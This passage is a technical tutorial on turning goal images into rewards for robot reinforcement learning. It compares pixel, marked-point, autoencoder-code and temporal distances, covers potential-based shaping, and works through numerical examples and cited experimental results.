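# Pixel, embedding and temporal distances as rewards for reaching visual goals

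## Turning a picture of the goal into a reward

In visual goal reaching, a problem in robot learning, an operator shows a robot a picture of the finished state, and the robot has to bring that state about. For example, an arm mounted over a table might have to move a small puck to the place shown in a photograph of the same table, called the goal image. Most recent systems that score a robot's progress take the goal in words instead, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, but a picture specifies physical details that a sentence leaves open, such as exactly where the puck should lie. It also records details that aren't part of the goal, like the lighting and the arm's position when the photograph was taken.

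To learn from the photograph, the robot needs a number that measures how far the current scene is from it. Researchers have computed this number from the pixels of the two images, from the codes a trained network assigns to them, or from an estimate of how many steps separate them.

### Learning from rewards, with the goal as an input

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, reaches a new state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$. A policy is the rule that picks the action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms do this by learning a Q-function, an estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

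An ordinary policy learns one task, but a goal-conditioned policy takes the goal $g$ as a second input, so one network can push the puck to any spot on the table. The reward and the Q-function then depend on $g$ as well. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) let the goal be any image the camera could take. As in most of this literature, they simplified the problem by treating the camera image as the full state, so $s$ and $g$ below both stand for images.

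### Why "the images match" almost never fires

The obvious reward is 1 when $s$ accomplishes $g$ and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward works well enough in a small grid world, where a program can list every state, and *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) calls training there straightforward. It breaks down with camera images, because a little sensor noise, a shifted shadow or an arm one millimetre to the left is enough to make two images of the same puck position differ. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) argue in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* that no two observations in a continuous space will ever be identical, so every attempt at the original goal counts as a failure.

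A reward for matching the goal exactly can be hard to learn from even without noise. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, built a toy world of $n$ bits in which each action flips one bit and the reward is −1 until the string equals a target string. A standard deep Q-learning algorithm solved it only up to 13 bits. Beyond about 40 bits, a learner will practically never reach the target by chance, so every reward it receives is −1.

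Engineers can avoid the matching problem by measuring the object directly. Lin and colleagues list motion-capture markers, inertial sensors and scales under the objects, but note that these all suit rope, cloth and food poorly, because every part would need its own sensor. If success can be detected, a sparse reward can work very well. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the robot a reward of −1 per step until it reached the goal. The resulting policies could beat those trained on denser rewards, even on the dense rewards' own measures. How often the untrained policy reached the goal by chance was a reliable early sign of whether learning would succeed.

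Hindsight relabelling stores a failed attempt a second time, replacing the intended goal with a state the attempt did reach. The attempt is a success at that new goal. The physics of the table does not depend on the robot's goal, so any algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose can learn from the relabelled attempt.

With relabelling, Andrychowicz and colleagues solved the toy world with up to 50 bits. They also trained a simulated arm to push, slide and lift objects almost perfectly, whereas the same algorithm without relabelling solved none of these three tasks. Lin and colleagues made the exact-match reward usable on images by replacing the goal image with the image the robot had just recorded, which necessarily matches itself. They trained policies for manipulating rope this way.

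In *GCHR* (2025), the pool of substitute goals contains only what the same trajectory went on to achieve, so if the arm never touches the puck, every relabelled goal shows the puck where it started. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists poor sample efficiency in complex environments as a weakness of relabelling. A reward based on distance can, at least in principle, be higher for a shove in the right direction than for no shove.

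### Level, threshold and decrease

Suppose someone supplies a function $d(s,g)$ that is zero at the goal and grows with remoteness from it. There are three common ways to make a reward of it:

- the level, $r = -d(s',g)$;
- a threshold, $r = \mathbb{1}[d(s',g) < \epsilon]$, which is 1 inside a tolerance $\epsilon$ and 0 outside;
- the one-step decrease, $r = d(s,g) - d(s',g)$.

The level and the decrease are shaped rewards, meaning that they change on the way to the goal. For a puck that starts 30 cm from its target, with $d$ in centimetres and $\epsilon$ = 2 cm, four steps might look like this:

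| Step | Distance afterwards | Level | Threshold | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −20 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 9 |

The level reward depends on where the puck is at each step. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the standard remedy for sparse rewards, and Nair and colleagues used it with distances between learned codes. It penalizes every step spent away from the goal, including step 3, where nothing happened. Similarly, a state that $d$ wrongly rates as close keeps earning a high reward for as long as the robot stays in it, and policies learn to exploit this.

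The threshold turns the distance back into a sparse reward, with a tolerance $\epsilon$ wide enough that the robot sometimes earns it. Lin and colleagues tested how reward errors affect learning by randomly corrupting the reward in an arm-reaching task, hiding true successes in some runs and inventing false ones in others. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but performance fell sharply as false successes became more common. False successes do more harm because they teach the robot to go to the wrong place, whereas missed ones slow learning. This favors a small $\epsilon$, which again makes the reward hard to reach.

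Rewarding the decrease in $d$ scores the robot's last move. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) used this reward with $d$ as a predicted number of steps, and used a threshold on the same $d$ to decide when an episode had succeeded. Without discounting, the decreases along a trajectory add up to the starting distance minus the final one (29 in the table), whatever path the robot took.

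Even with an accurate $d$, any of these formulas can fail. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried level and decrease rewards on their simulated arm, using the object's true distance from its target, which is better information than any camera-based method has. Every version failed on every task, with and without relabelling. They suggest two causes. The shaped reward differs from the success condition, which requires only that the object end up within some radius of the target. It also penalises a clumsy first push in the wrong direction, and some of their robots learned not to touch the box.

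### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Careless shaping can slow learning or, worse, teach the wrong behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) retells a 1998 example in which a learner riding a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles to collect that reward repeatedly.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the classic answer a year later, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and add to the task's own reward the term

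$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The shaping term does not change the optimal policies. With $\Phi = -d$, it becomes $d(s,g) - \gamma\, d(s',g)$, which is the one-step decrease in distance to the goal, with the next state's distance discounted by $\gamma$.

In the proof, the discounted shaping terms over $T$ steps telescope to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows. The second depends only on the starting state, so every policy gets the same bonus. If episodes end, the potential has to be zero in the final state. A distance is zero at the goal, but not when a time limit cuts an attempt short and the learner treats the cutoff as the end of the episode.

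With the shaping term, moving the puck toward the goal and back gives no more reward than leaving it still. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the puck moves from 20 cm to 10 cm from the goal and back again. The shaping terms are $20 - 9 = 11$ and $10 - 18 = -8$. Discounting turns the second into −7.2, so the total is 3.8. Leaving the puck at 20 cm for two steps gives 2 and then, after discounting, 1.8, which also totals 3.8. The plain decrease in distance doesn't multiply the new distance by $\gamma$, so the same excursion gives $10 - 9 = 1$, while leaving the puck still gives 0.

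*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds however bad the potential is, which makes it attractive for learned distances, since they are never quite right. But the guarantee applies only to terms added to an existing task reward, and Bahrpeyma excludes rewards that replace that reward. A robot that has only a goal image usually has no other reward. In that case, the potential term alone gives all policies the same return, while a level reward makes $d$ itself the objective, errors included. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. In tabular Q-learning, the shaping term has the same effect as starting the Q-values at $\Phi$, so a good potential amounts to a good initial estimate of the Q-values.

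What about the plain decrease used as the whole reward? Ghasemipour and colleagues split it up, which in terms of $d$ reads

$$d(s,g) - d(s',g) = \big[d(s,g) - \gamma\, d(s',g)\big] - (1-\gamma)\, d(s',g).$$

The bracket is a shaping term, so it doesn't affect how policies compare. The remaining term is a level reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which is one tenth at the $\gamma = 0.9$ they used. So, given the same condition on how episodes end, rewarding the level and rewarding the decrease favour the same policies in the long run. In practice, rewarding the decrease gives a steadier learning signal, because subtracting the value of the current state reduces the variance of the estimated returns.

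### The same distance as a planning cost

A robot can also use $d$ without training a policy on it. A planner proposes many short action sequences, a world model (a network that predicts future images or codes from actions) forecasts where each one leads, and the robot starts executing the sequence whose forecast has the smallest $d$. The distance is then a planning objective. *Visual Foresight* (2018) compared several such objectives, including the distance in the image between chosen points on an object and their target positions, and the output of a classifier trained on a few example goal images.

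Zhang and colleagues observe that a reward can correctly detect final success and still be useless for planning, because a planner has to rank many hypothetical states and needs a measure that varies smoothly between them and is quick to compute.

### What the distance has to get right

A useful distance should decrease along every efficient route to the goal. Suppose the arm is to the left of the puck and has to push it left. The arm must first move around to the puck's right side, and the puck stays still while it does. A distance that depends only on the puck does not change during this move, and one that includes the arm may well increase if the goal photograph shows the arm somewhere else. In both cases, a learner that greedily follows the distance can get stuck in a local optimum, where no small move reduces the distance. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned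 Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as the long-standing weakness of simple distance rewards.

The reward should also ignore distractors such as shadows and passers-by. The most troublesome distractor is usually the robot itself. The robot controls its arm directly, whereas an object such as a puck moves only through contact. *ROLL* (2020) argues that people who photograph a goal mostly care about the parts of the scene that the robot doesn't directly control. But the arm is often larger in the picture and far easier to put in place. *Know Thyself* (2021) measured this effect in a simulated block-pushing task. The planner used the simulator's true physics, so any failure had to come from the cost function. The goal image showed an object 10 cm from its start and no robot. With a pixel cost function, the planner succeeded only 16% of the time because it chose actions that moved the arm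 out of the frame. Ignoring the robot's own pixels raised the success rate to 95%.

Better networks have not solved the problem of the robot's arm appearing in the images. In *DOCK* (2026), a learned planning cost solved 15 of 21 tasks on images without the arm. With the arm visible, one version solved 12 and the other 9. The training images had never included the robot. Deleting the arm from the images does not always work either, because some goals involve the arm, such as "holding the puck".

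Finally, the distance has to stay correct on states that the policy reaches only as it improves. The images used to train $d$ often come from random actions, and a better policy soon produces scenes that they lack, such as the puck in a far corner or the gripper closed around it. The states that matter most for finishing the task are therefore often the ones on which $d$ has had the least training. Nair and colleagues warned that their network could assign arbitrary codes to such scenes, and kept training it on new images as the robot practised.

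### Pixels, embeddings and steps

Pixel distance is the mean squared or Euclidean difference between the pixel values of the current image and the goal image. It needs no training data, so it has no learned part that can fail on an unfamiliar scene. It is zero when the images are identical. Every pixel counts equally, whether it belongs to the puck, the arm or the tabletop.

Embedding distance compares the current image $s$ with the goal image $g$ after a trained encoder $e$ has turned each into a vector, called an embedding. The distance is $\lVert e(s) - e(g)\rVert$ or a similar measure such as the cosine distance. The encoder is meant to place images of similar situations close together even when their pixels differ. Which differences affect the distance depends on how the encoder was trained. An encoder trained to reconstruct images keeps whatever helps redraw them, while one trained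 to infer the robot's actions tends to keep what those actions change.

Temporal distance is the number of time steps needed to get from one state to another. It suits this task because an arm on the wrong side of the puck is more steps from the goal, however similar the two images look. It can also differ by direction, because knocking the puck off the table takes a moment but getting it back may be impossible. A network can learn temporal distance by step-count regression, which means predicting how many steps separated two images in recorded trajectories, or by bootstrapping, which adds one step to the network's own estimate of the remaining distance. The number of steps always depends on the policy, though. A hesitant human operator, a random policy and the best possible controller would each take a different number of steps to get between the same two images.

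## Comparing images pixel by pixel

For two images with $N$ brightness values each, the simplest form of pixel distance is the sum of squared differences,

$$d(s,g) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - g_i)^2.$$

Dividing the sum of squared differences by $N$ gives the mean squared error, while taking the square root of the sum gives the Euclidean distance. All three rank images by closeness to the goal in the same order, so a planner that scores only the last image of each forecast picks the same plan whichever it uses. A policy trained on the sum of rewards over time may still differ depending on which distance is used.

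Pixel distance needs no training, and it is zero only when an image is identical to the goal image, whereas an encoder can give two different scenes the same code. It also suits planners that forecast video, because they can compare the predicted images directly with the goal.

Engineers have long used pixel comparison in visual servoing, which steers a robot by continuous feedback from a camera. Older methods track corners, lines or printed patterns. *A Closed-Loop Multi-perspective Visual Servoing Approach with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes direct, or photometric, methods, which use pixel brightness instead. The controller calculates how a small camera movement would change the brightness of each pixel, then moves the robot to reduce the difference from the target image. According to *Student Mixture Model Based Visual Servoing* (2020), these methods converge only if the current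 and target images already overlap a great deal, and changes in lighting disrupt them.

*Direct Visual Servoing Based on Discrete Orthogonal Moments* (2023) replaced raw pixels with moments, which are weighted sums over the whole image. Control using low-order moments, which capture only coarse structure, converged faster, but control using high-order moments ended closer to the target.

Some recent work still uses pixel comparison. In *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling*, Ko, Chan and colleagues (2025) had a network generate several candidate videos of a task, and after each failure chose the candidate least like the plans that had failed. Euclidean distance on raw pixels worked "surprisingly well". When they altered the backgrounds at random, pixel distance did worse at opening a box but better at sliding a brick than features from DINO, a widely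 used pretrained image encoder. They suggest that DINO discards fine spatial detail that the brick task needs. However, their system compares plans with one another and does not need to measure progress towards a goal image.

### An arm of 400 pixels and a puck of 16

Consider a 64 by 64 pixel greyscale image with a background of 0. The arm is a 20 by 20 square and the puck a 4 by 4 square, both with brightness 1. If both are away from their places in the goal image, with no overlap, the arm contributes 800 to the squared error, 400 for the pixels it wrongly covers and 400 for those it should cover but doesn't. The puck contributes 32 in the same way.

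| Scene | Error from arm | Error from puck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both away from their goal places | 800 | 32 | 832 |
| Puck in place, arm away | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Arm in place, puck 30 pixels away | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Arm in place, puck 10 pixels away | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Arm one pixel off, puck 10 pixels away | 40 | 32 | 72 |

Matching the arm and ignoring the puck removes 96% of the error, while delivering the puck and leaving the arm beside it removes 4%. Misplacing the arm by one pixel adds 40 to the error, which is more than the puck can ever contribute.

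Pushing the puck from 30 pixels away to 10 leaves the pixel error unchanged, because the same number of pixels are wrong. The error starts to fall only when the puck overlaps its target, which for a square this size happens in the last four pixels. Until then, all small pushes score the same. *Robustness via Retrying* (Ebert, Dasari and colleagues, 2018) gives this missing gradient as one reason for rejecting pixel error as a planning cost.

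The imbalance between arm and object is just as clear in realistic scenes. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured it in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They placed the arm and the object independently in 30 configurations per task, then compared the effect of moving only the hand 5 cm out of place with that of moving only the object by the margin that separates success from failure. Across nine object tasks, the hand error produced a raw pixel distance 6.3 to 35 times as large as the object error did. Learned features from DINOv2 and two other encoders reduced the bias but did not remove it, with ratios of roughly 2 to 14.

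With a pixel-based cost, the planner in *Know Thyself* moved the arm out of the frame instead of moving the object. In a milder failure that *Visual Foresight* describes as common, the planner puts the arm where the goal image shows it and ignores the smaller objects. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) still gives the arm's dominance of pixel distances as the reason planners moved from pixels to embeddings.

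Sakib and colleagues also tested how well pixel and embedding distances rank small moves in simulated mazes, where only the agent moves. They took a recorded position and two of its neighbours, one of them nearer the goal, and checked whether the nearer one had the smaller distance. One hop from the goal (about five time steps), distances from raw pixels and from five learned encoders were all correct at least 85% of the time in a medium-sized maze. At six hops, accuracy was between 52% and 65%, where 50% is chance. In a larger maze, pixels scored 59% at six hops, and a fully trained world model's embeddings scored 57%. So a better encoder didn't extend the range over which distance is useful, at least where walls and corridors separate places that look alike.

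Pixel comparison is also poorly suited to goals that many arrangements satisfy. *Visual Foresight* tested pixel error on 20 tasks in which a real robot had to put one object in a given position relative to another, for example to its left. A classifier trained to infer the goal from five example images did substantially better than either pixel error or a distance between codes. Any distance to a single picture, whether it compares pixels or codes, penalises the other arrangements that satisfy the goal.

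### Changes the robot did not make

A change of light affects every pixel at once. In the example, if the arm and the puck are both exactly in place but the whole image is brighter by 0.1, each of the 4,096 pixels adds 0.01 to the squared error, for a total of about 41. If the reward threshold is tight enough to detect a missing puck, the agent will never receive the reward under this lighting.

This affects a planner less, because the extra error is about the same for every plan it compares. Changes in brightness that depend on the robot's actions affect it more, such as a shadow that follows the arm or a camera that adjusts its exposure when the arm enters the picture.

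Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019) say in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* that pixel error makes a poor reward because of lighting, exposure and distractor objects. In their simulated test, a two-jointed arm had to reach a coloured block. Policies trained on three learned distances got close to the block, but the policy trained on pixel distance did poorly. The experiment did not deliberately vary the lighting, so the missing gradient may explain this result just as well. Pixel distance also failed on their simulated rope task, though it has done better on other rope and fabric tasks.

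Moving the camera is worse, because it shifts the minimum of the error. If someone knocks the camera and the picture moves four pixels to the side, the arm contributes 160 to the error and the puck 32, even when everything is in the right place. The robot can bring both contributions back to zero by moving the arm and the puck to the wrong positions.

Most recent tests of such changes use policies that take images as input, so they measure the effect on image-based control in general rather than on pixel distance. In *M-WAM* (2026), the comparison policies' success rates fell by 39 to 57 percentage points when the cameras were raised by 5 cm, and by 7 to 12 points when the images were dimmed to 30% of their brightness. The new method lost under 7 points in either case, but its developers had recalibrated it for the new camera position. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ lost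 16 points on average when four cameras moved to poses absent from its training, while a policy built for configurable cameras lost less than one. *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.1% success over four tasks on real robots for a policy that had learned from a single viewpoint. Success rose to 68.1% when training also taught the network where the gripper and the objects were relative to the camera.

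Planners that use an embedding distance are more similar to those that use pixel distance, and they are also fragile. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) changed one colour at a time in Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher must slide a T-shaped block to a target pose. LeWM and PLDM are world models that learn their own encoder, while DINO-WM uses DINO features.

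| Colour changed | LeWM success | PLDM success | DINO-WM success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background | 6% | 6% | 10% |

Changing the background colour hurt LeWM and PLDM the most, even though the background is irrelevant to the task. The distance may not be the only cause, since the world models also had to predict scenes in unfamiliar colours. Adding a few coloured squares as distractors had little effect, but success fell quickly as more were added.

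*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this fragility. A network trained to predict its own future codes can do so most easily by encoding whatever hardly changes, such as the background. Pretrained encoders have a similar bias. In a maze image, DINOv2's features varied most along a direction that mainly reflected the background and layout.

*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) altered the appearance of simulated houses and found that larger pixel changes generally did more harm to trained agents' performance. The drop in success had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the mean difference per pixel. But the exceptions are the cases that matter for a goal distance. Giving the goal object a new look shifted the image's colours by about one grey level, and one agent's success fell from 94% to 58%. New lighting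 shifted them by about five levels and made no difference.

A moving distractor mostly adds noise to the reward. If a passer-by covers 600 background pixels in the example, the error rises by 600, and a robot rewarded for the decrease in distance receives 600 when the person walks off, nearly twenty times the 32 it could earn with the puck. Since the robot's actions don't affect the passer-by, the effect averages out over many attempts, but the robot needs many more attempts to detect the reward from the puck.

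By contrast, the robot can exploit occlusion. If it parks the arm over the misplaced puck, the 16 pixels that the puck wrongly covered now count as part of the arm's error. The puck's share drops from 32 pixels to 16, although the puck hasn't moved.

Planners face a further problem, also raised by Ebert and colleagues, because video prediction models produce blurred images. When the outcome is uncertain, a network trained on squared error minimizes its expected error by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a rough shove is equally likely to send the puck to any of 16 separate places, none of them the goal. The forecast then shows 16 faint pucks, each with a brightness of 1/16. Together they add an error of 1, and the empty goal position adds 16, for a total of 17. A careful plan that leaves one sharp puck in the wrong place has an error of 32. Pixel error therefore favours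 the plan whose outcome the model is less able to predict.

### Measuring how far marked points must move

Ebert and colleagues kept the goal image but compared only the position of a marked point in it with the forecast. The user marks a point on the object in the starting image, $d_0$, and the same point in the goal image, $d_g$. The method scores each plan by the predicted distance between the marked point and $d_g$, with lower scores being better. If the puck moves from 30 pixels away to 10, the score falls from 30 to 10, regardless of where the arm is.

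To use this cost, the robot has to know where the marked point is now. A second network, the registration network, takes two images and outputs a flow map $F$, an arrow for every pixel that leads to the matching pixel in the other image. The robot registers the current image $I_t$ against both the starting image and the goal image, which gives two estimates of the point's current position:

$$\hat d_{0,t} = d_0 + F_{0\leftarrow t}(d_0), \qquad \hat d_{g,t} = d_g + F_{g\leftarrow t}(d_g).$$

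In practice it takes the median arrow over a small neighbourhood of the mark, which makes the estimate steadier. Starting from each estimate, the video prediction model forecasts where a candidate plan would carry the point, as a probability distribution over image positions. The cost is the expected distance to the goal point, summed over the $H$ predicted steps:

$$c_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat d_{\tau,i} - d_g \rVert_2, \qquad c = \lambda_0 c_0 + \lambda_g c_g.$$

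Registration works best on images that resemble each other, so the match with the starting image tends to get worse as the object moves, and the match with the goal image gets better. The weights $\lambda$ favour whichever currently works. For each registration, let $e_i$ be the difference in colour between the marked pixel and the pixel that the network matched to it. Then

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1/e_i}{1/e_0 + 1/e_g}.$$

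If the colour difference is 0.1 for the starting image and 0.3 for the goal image, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Pixel comparison thus still serves as a check on a single match. This check can fail, because the network may have matched the mark to another object of the same colour.

Registration would not have been enough without the user's marks. Ebert and colleagues considered averaging the length of the arrows over the whole image, which gives a useful signal even when objects don't overlap. But the arm would dominate that average too, because it covers more pixels.

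Neither network needed human labels. Two robot arms moved at random to collect 20,000 pushing trajectories and 15,000 with gripper control, and both networks trained on this data. The registration network learned to warp one frame of a trajectory to match another, pixel by pixel. The gap between the frames grew from one step to eight during training.

The test used objects the robot had never handled. Success meant bringing the object within 15 pixels of the goal, or about 7.5 cm.

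| How the robot located the marked point | 15 short pushes (15 cm) | 20 long pushes (30 cm on average) |
|---|---|---|
| The video model's own earlier forecasts | 83% | 20% |
| A standard object tracker | 83% | 45% |
| The registration network | 83% | 66% |

On long pushes, small forecast errors add up until the robot loses track of the object it was moving. With registration, it can find the object again and retry. All the methods compared used marked points, so the gap between 20% and 66% measures the value of finding the point again. Whole-image pixel error was not tested, so the results don't show the advantage over it.

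*Visual Foresight*, which has largely the same authors, also used marked points without registration, on 16 harder tasks, including folding cloth. The robot brought the object within the same tolerance of the goal in 75% of trials, compared with 19% for a scripted routine that grasped the object at the marked point and carried it to the goal.

The method requires considerable work from the user, who has to supply a goal image and mark every relevant object in both the start and goal images. This includes objects that must stay still, whose start and goal positions are the same. Marks from one camera specify a position only in the image plane, so lifting an object to a given height requires a second camera and a second set of marks. A single point also does not specify the object's rotation.

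The objects also have to remain visible. In *Visual Foresight*, a robot had to push one object around another that the gripper sometimes hid. One video model built each frame only from the previous one, so it erased hidden objects, and the robot moved the target less than 1 pixel closer to its goal on average. With a model that could also copy from the first frame, the average rose to 10.6 pixels, in images 64 pixels wide. The method still could not handle tasks that end with the object out of sight, such as putting it in a box and closing the lid.

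Point-based costs are still used, and they depend on how the planner extracts a point's position from a forecast. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) compares three costs on selected episodes. In a Push-T episode, when the planner compared keypoint coordinates, the forecast showed the block in its goal pose while the real block stayed rotated away from it. When the planner compared whole-image features, the forecast was accurate but the plan missed the goal. The planner succeeded when it compared heatmaps, which show how likely each keypoint is to be at each place in the image.

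## Distance between autoencoder codes

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learn to copy an image. The encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder redraws the image from the code alone. If every image shows the same table and only the positions of the arm and the puck vary, two coordinates for each are enough to redraw the image, so a code of only a few numbers should end up recording those positions. The distance between two codes would then resemble the distance between two states, and it would shrink as the puck moved from 30 pixels to 10 pixels from its goal, a range over which pixel error stays flat.

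Training an autoencoder to copy its input does not guarantee that neighbouring puck positions get nearby codes. The encoder could scatter those positions across the code space, and the decoder could still learn to reconstruct the images. Much of the research on these codes is about constraining how they are arranged.

### From policy inputs to goal costs

Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, compressed noisy 30 by 30 pixel images of an agent in a small maze to two numbers. They divided the maze into 36 tiles and found that codes from the same tile formed clusters with almost no overlap. A classifier that saw only the codes named the wrong tile 20% of the time, and was rarely off by more than one tile. With two principal components, a linear summary of the same length, the error was 60%. A policy that took the codes as input came within half a step of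 the shortest path. However, the environment supplied the reward, which was −1 for every step outside the goal area, so the experiment tested the codes as a description of the state but didn't test the distance between them as a reward.

Watter, Springenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Embed to Control*, did use the distance, as a planning cost:

$$c(z_t,u_t) = (z_t - z_{\text{goal}})^\top R_z\,(z_t - z_{\text{goal}}) + u_t^\top R_u\, u_t.$$

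Here $z_t$ is the code of the current image, $z_{\text{goal}}$ the code of the goal image, $u_t$ the action, and $R_z$ and $R_u$ are weight matrices. The new method added a training condition that, near any given state, a linear function of the current code and the action must predict the next code. In one task, an agent had to get past six obstacles to a corner of the picture. The new method succeeded every time, while planning on the codes of ordinary autoencoders never succeeded, although one of them reconstructed test images better than the new method did. On a pendulum task, the new method succeeded 90% of the time and the ordinary codes again never did. So a code can reconstruct images well and still be useless for control. It is unclear how much of the failure was due to the distance, because the ordinary autoencoders also predicted future images far less accurately.

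Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, built the layout into the network by allowing the code to contain nothing except image positions. The encoder produces 16 maps of activations $a_{ij}$, one value per pixel $(i,j)$, and reduces each map to a single point:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}/\alpha}}{\sum_{i'j'} e^{a_{i'j'}/\alpha}}, \qquad f = \Big(\sum_{ij} i\, s_{ij},\ \sum_{ij} j\, s_{ij}\Big).$$

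The temperature $\alpha$ is learned, and $f$ is usually located at the activation's peak. The decoder reconstructs a small greyscale version of the image from these 16 points. The cost function depends on how far the points are from their positions in the goal image, and it includes a separate target for the arm's pose. The points replace marks that a user would otherwise have to place. A PR2 robot that pushed a Lego block 30 cm across a table left it 0.9 cm from its target on average, compared with 4.6 cm for a controller without vision.

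A more conventional autoencoder in the same test had a lower reconstruction error than the spatial one (5.29 against 6.01), but the controllers trained on its codes became unstable. Some of the spatial autoencoder's points also followed changes in lighting and camera exposure, because modelling those changes improved the reconstructions. Finn and colleagues took fifty pictures of the goal over two seconds and discarded every point that did not show up clearly in all of them. Without this step, their controller also became unstable.

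### The reward in RIG

Reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), the method of Nair and colleagues, made code distance the whole reward for a policy that accepts any goal image. Its codes come from a variational autoencoder (VAE). For each number in the code, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. Training maximises

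$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|s)}\big[\log p(s\,|\,z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|s)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder redraws the image $s$ from the sampled code $z$, added up over all pixels. The second penalises the encoder's distribution $q(z|s)$ for departing from a standard normal distribution $p(z)$. It works out to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12 \sum_i \big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\big),$$

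so recording a number precisely, with a small $\sigma_i$, has a price. The factor $\beta$, which RIG set to 5, scales that price.

Because the decoder has to reconstruct pictures from noisy codes, neighbouring codes must decode to similar pictures. This is the main reason to expect distances between VAE codes to be more meaningful than distances between ordinary autoencoder codes. In RIG's tests, distances between ordinary codes often failed to produce meaningful behaviour when used as rewards. The VAE also supplies practice goals, because a random draw from $p(z)$ usually represents a plausible scene.

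For the reward, let $z$ and $z_g$ be the encoder's means for the current image and the goal image. The general form is

$$r = -\lVert z - z_g\rVert_A = -\sqrt{(z-z_g)^\top A\,(z-z_g)},$$

where the matrix $A$ weights the parts of the code. One natural choice puts $1/\sigma_i^2$ on the diagonal of $A$. This gives the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference in units of the encoder's own uncertainty. It also has a reading in terms of probability. The log probability density that the encoder assigns to the goal code, given the current image, is

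$$\log q(z_g\,|\,s) = -\tfrac12 \sum_i \frac{(z_i - z_{g,i})^2}{\sigma_i^2} - \sum_i \ln \sigma_i + \text{const}.$$

The first sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance. As long as the $\sigma_i$ hardly change from image to image, reducing that distance is the same as making the goal code more probable.

The Euclidean distance, with $A$ equal to the identity matrix, worked better in practice than the Mahalanobis distance. Nair and colleagues suspect that very small variances made some rewards very large. Suppose a code has two numbers, each 0.5 away from the goal, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.01. The Euclidean distance is about 0.7. The Mahalanobis distance is about 50, nearly all of it from the second number. If that number's standard deviation fell to 0.005 in the next frame, the penalty would double even if nothing had moved.

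### Tests against pixel distance

The cleanest test of RIG's reward compared it with alternatives on three simulated tasks while keeping everything else the same. Euclidean distance between codes consistently matched or beat both Mahalanobis distance and pixel error, and on puck pushing the policy learned faster with it than with pixel error. However, the pixel reward was at a disadvantage because many training goals were codes with no photograph, so it had to compare the camera image with an image decoded from the goal code. The simulated scores also counted the distances of both the arm and the puck from their goal positions, so a policy could earn part of its score by placing the arm correctly.

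The test on a real Sawyer arm measured only the puck's distance from the goal, by hand. After about 25,000 samples, RIG left the puck 4.5 ± 2.5 cm away over 15 trials. A baseline that used pixel error as its reward left it 14.9 ± 5.4 cm away. The gap is large, but the baseline's policy also learned from raw images instead of codes, and its relabelling used only states the robot had reached, whereas RIG's also used sampled codes.

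The learning curve for this experiment is weaker evidence than the 15 trials. The robot had no measurement of the puck's position during training, so the curve plots the code-distance reward. Its steady rise shows that the policy got better at reducing the distance, but a policy that learned only to put the arm in the right place could also produce a rising curve.

In other settings, autoencoder codes had a smaller advantage over pixels. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) compared pixel distance, distance between the codes of an ordinary autoencoder, and a classifier that had learned from many other tasks to recognise success. Each method used five example images of the goal.

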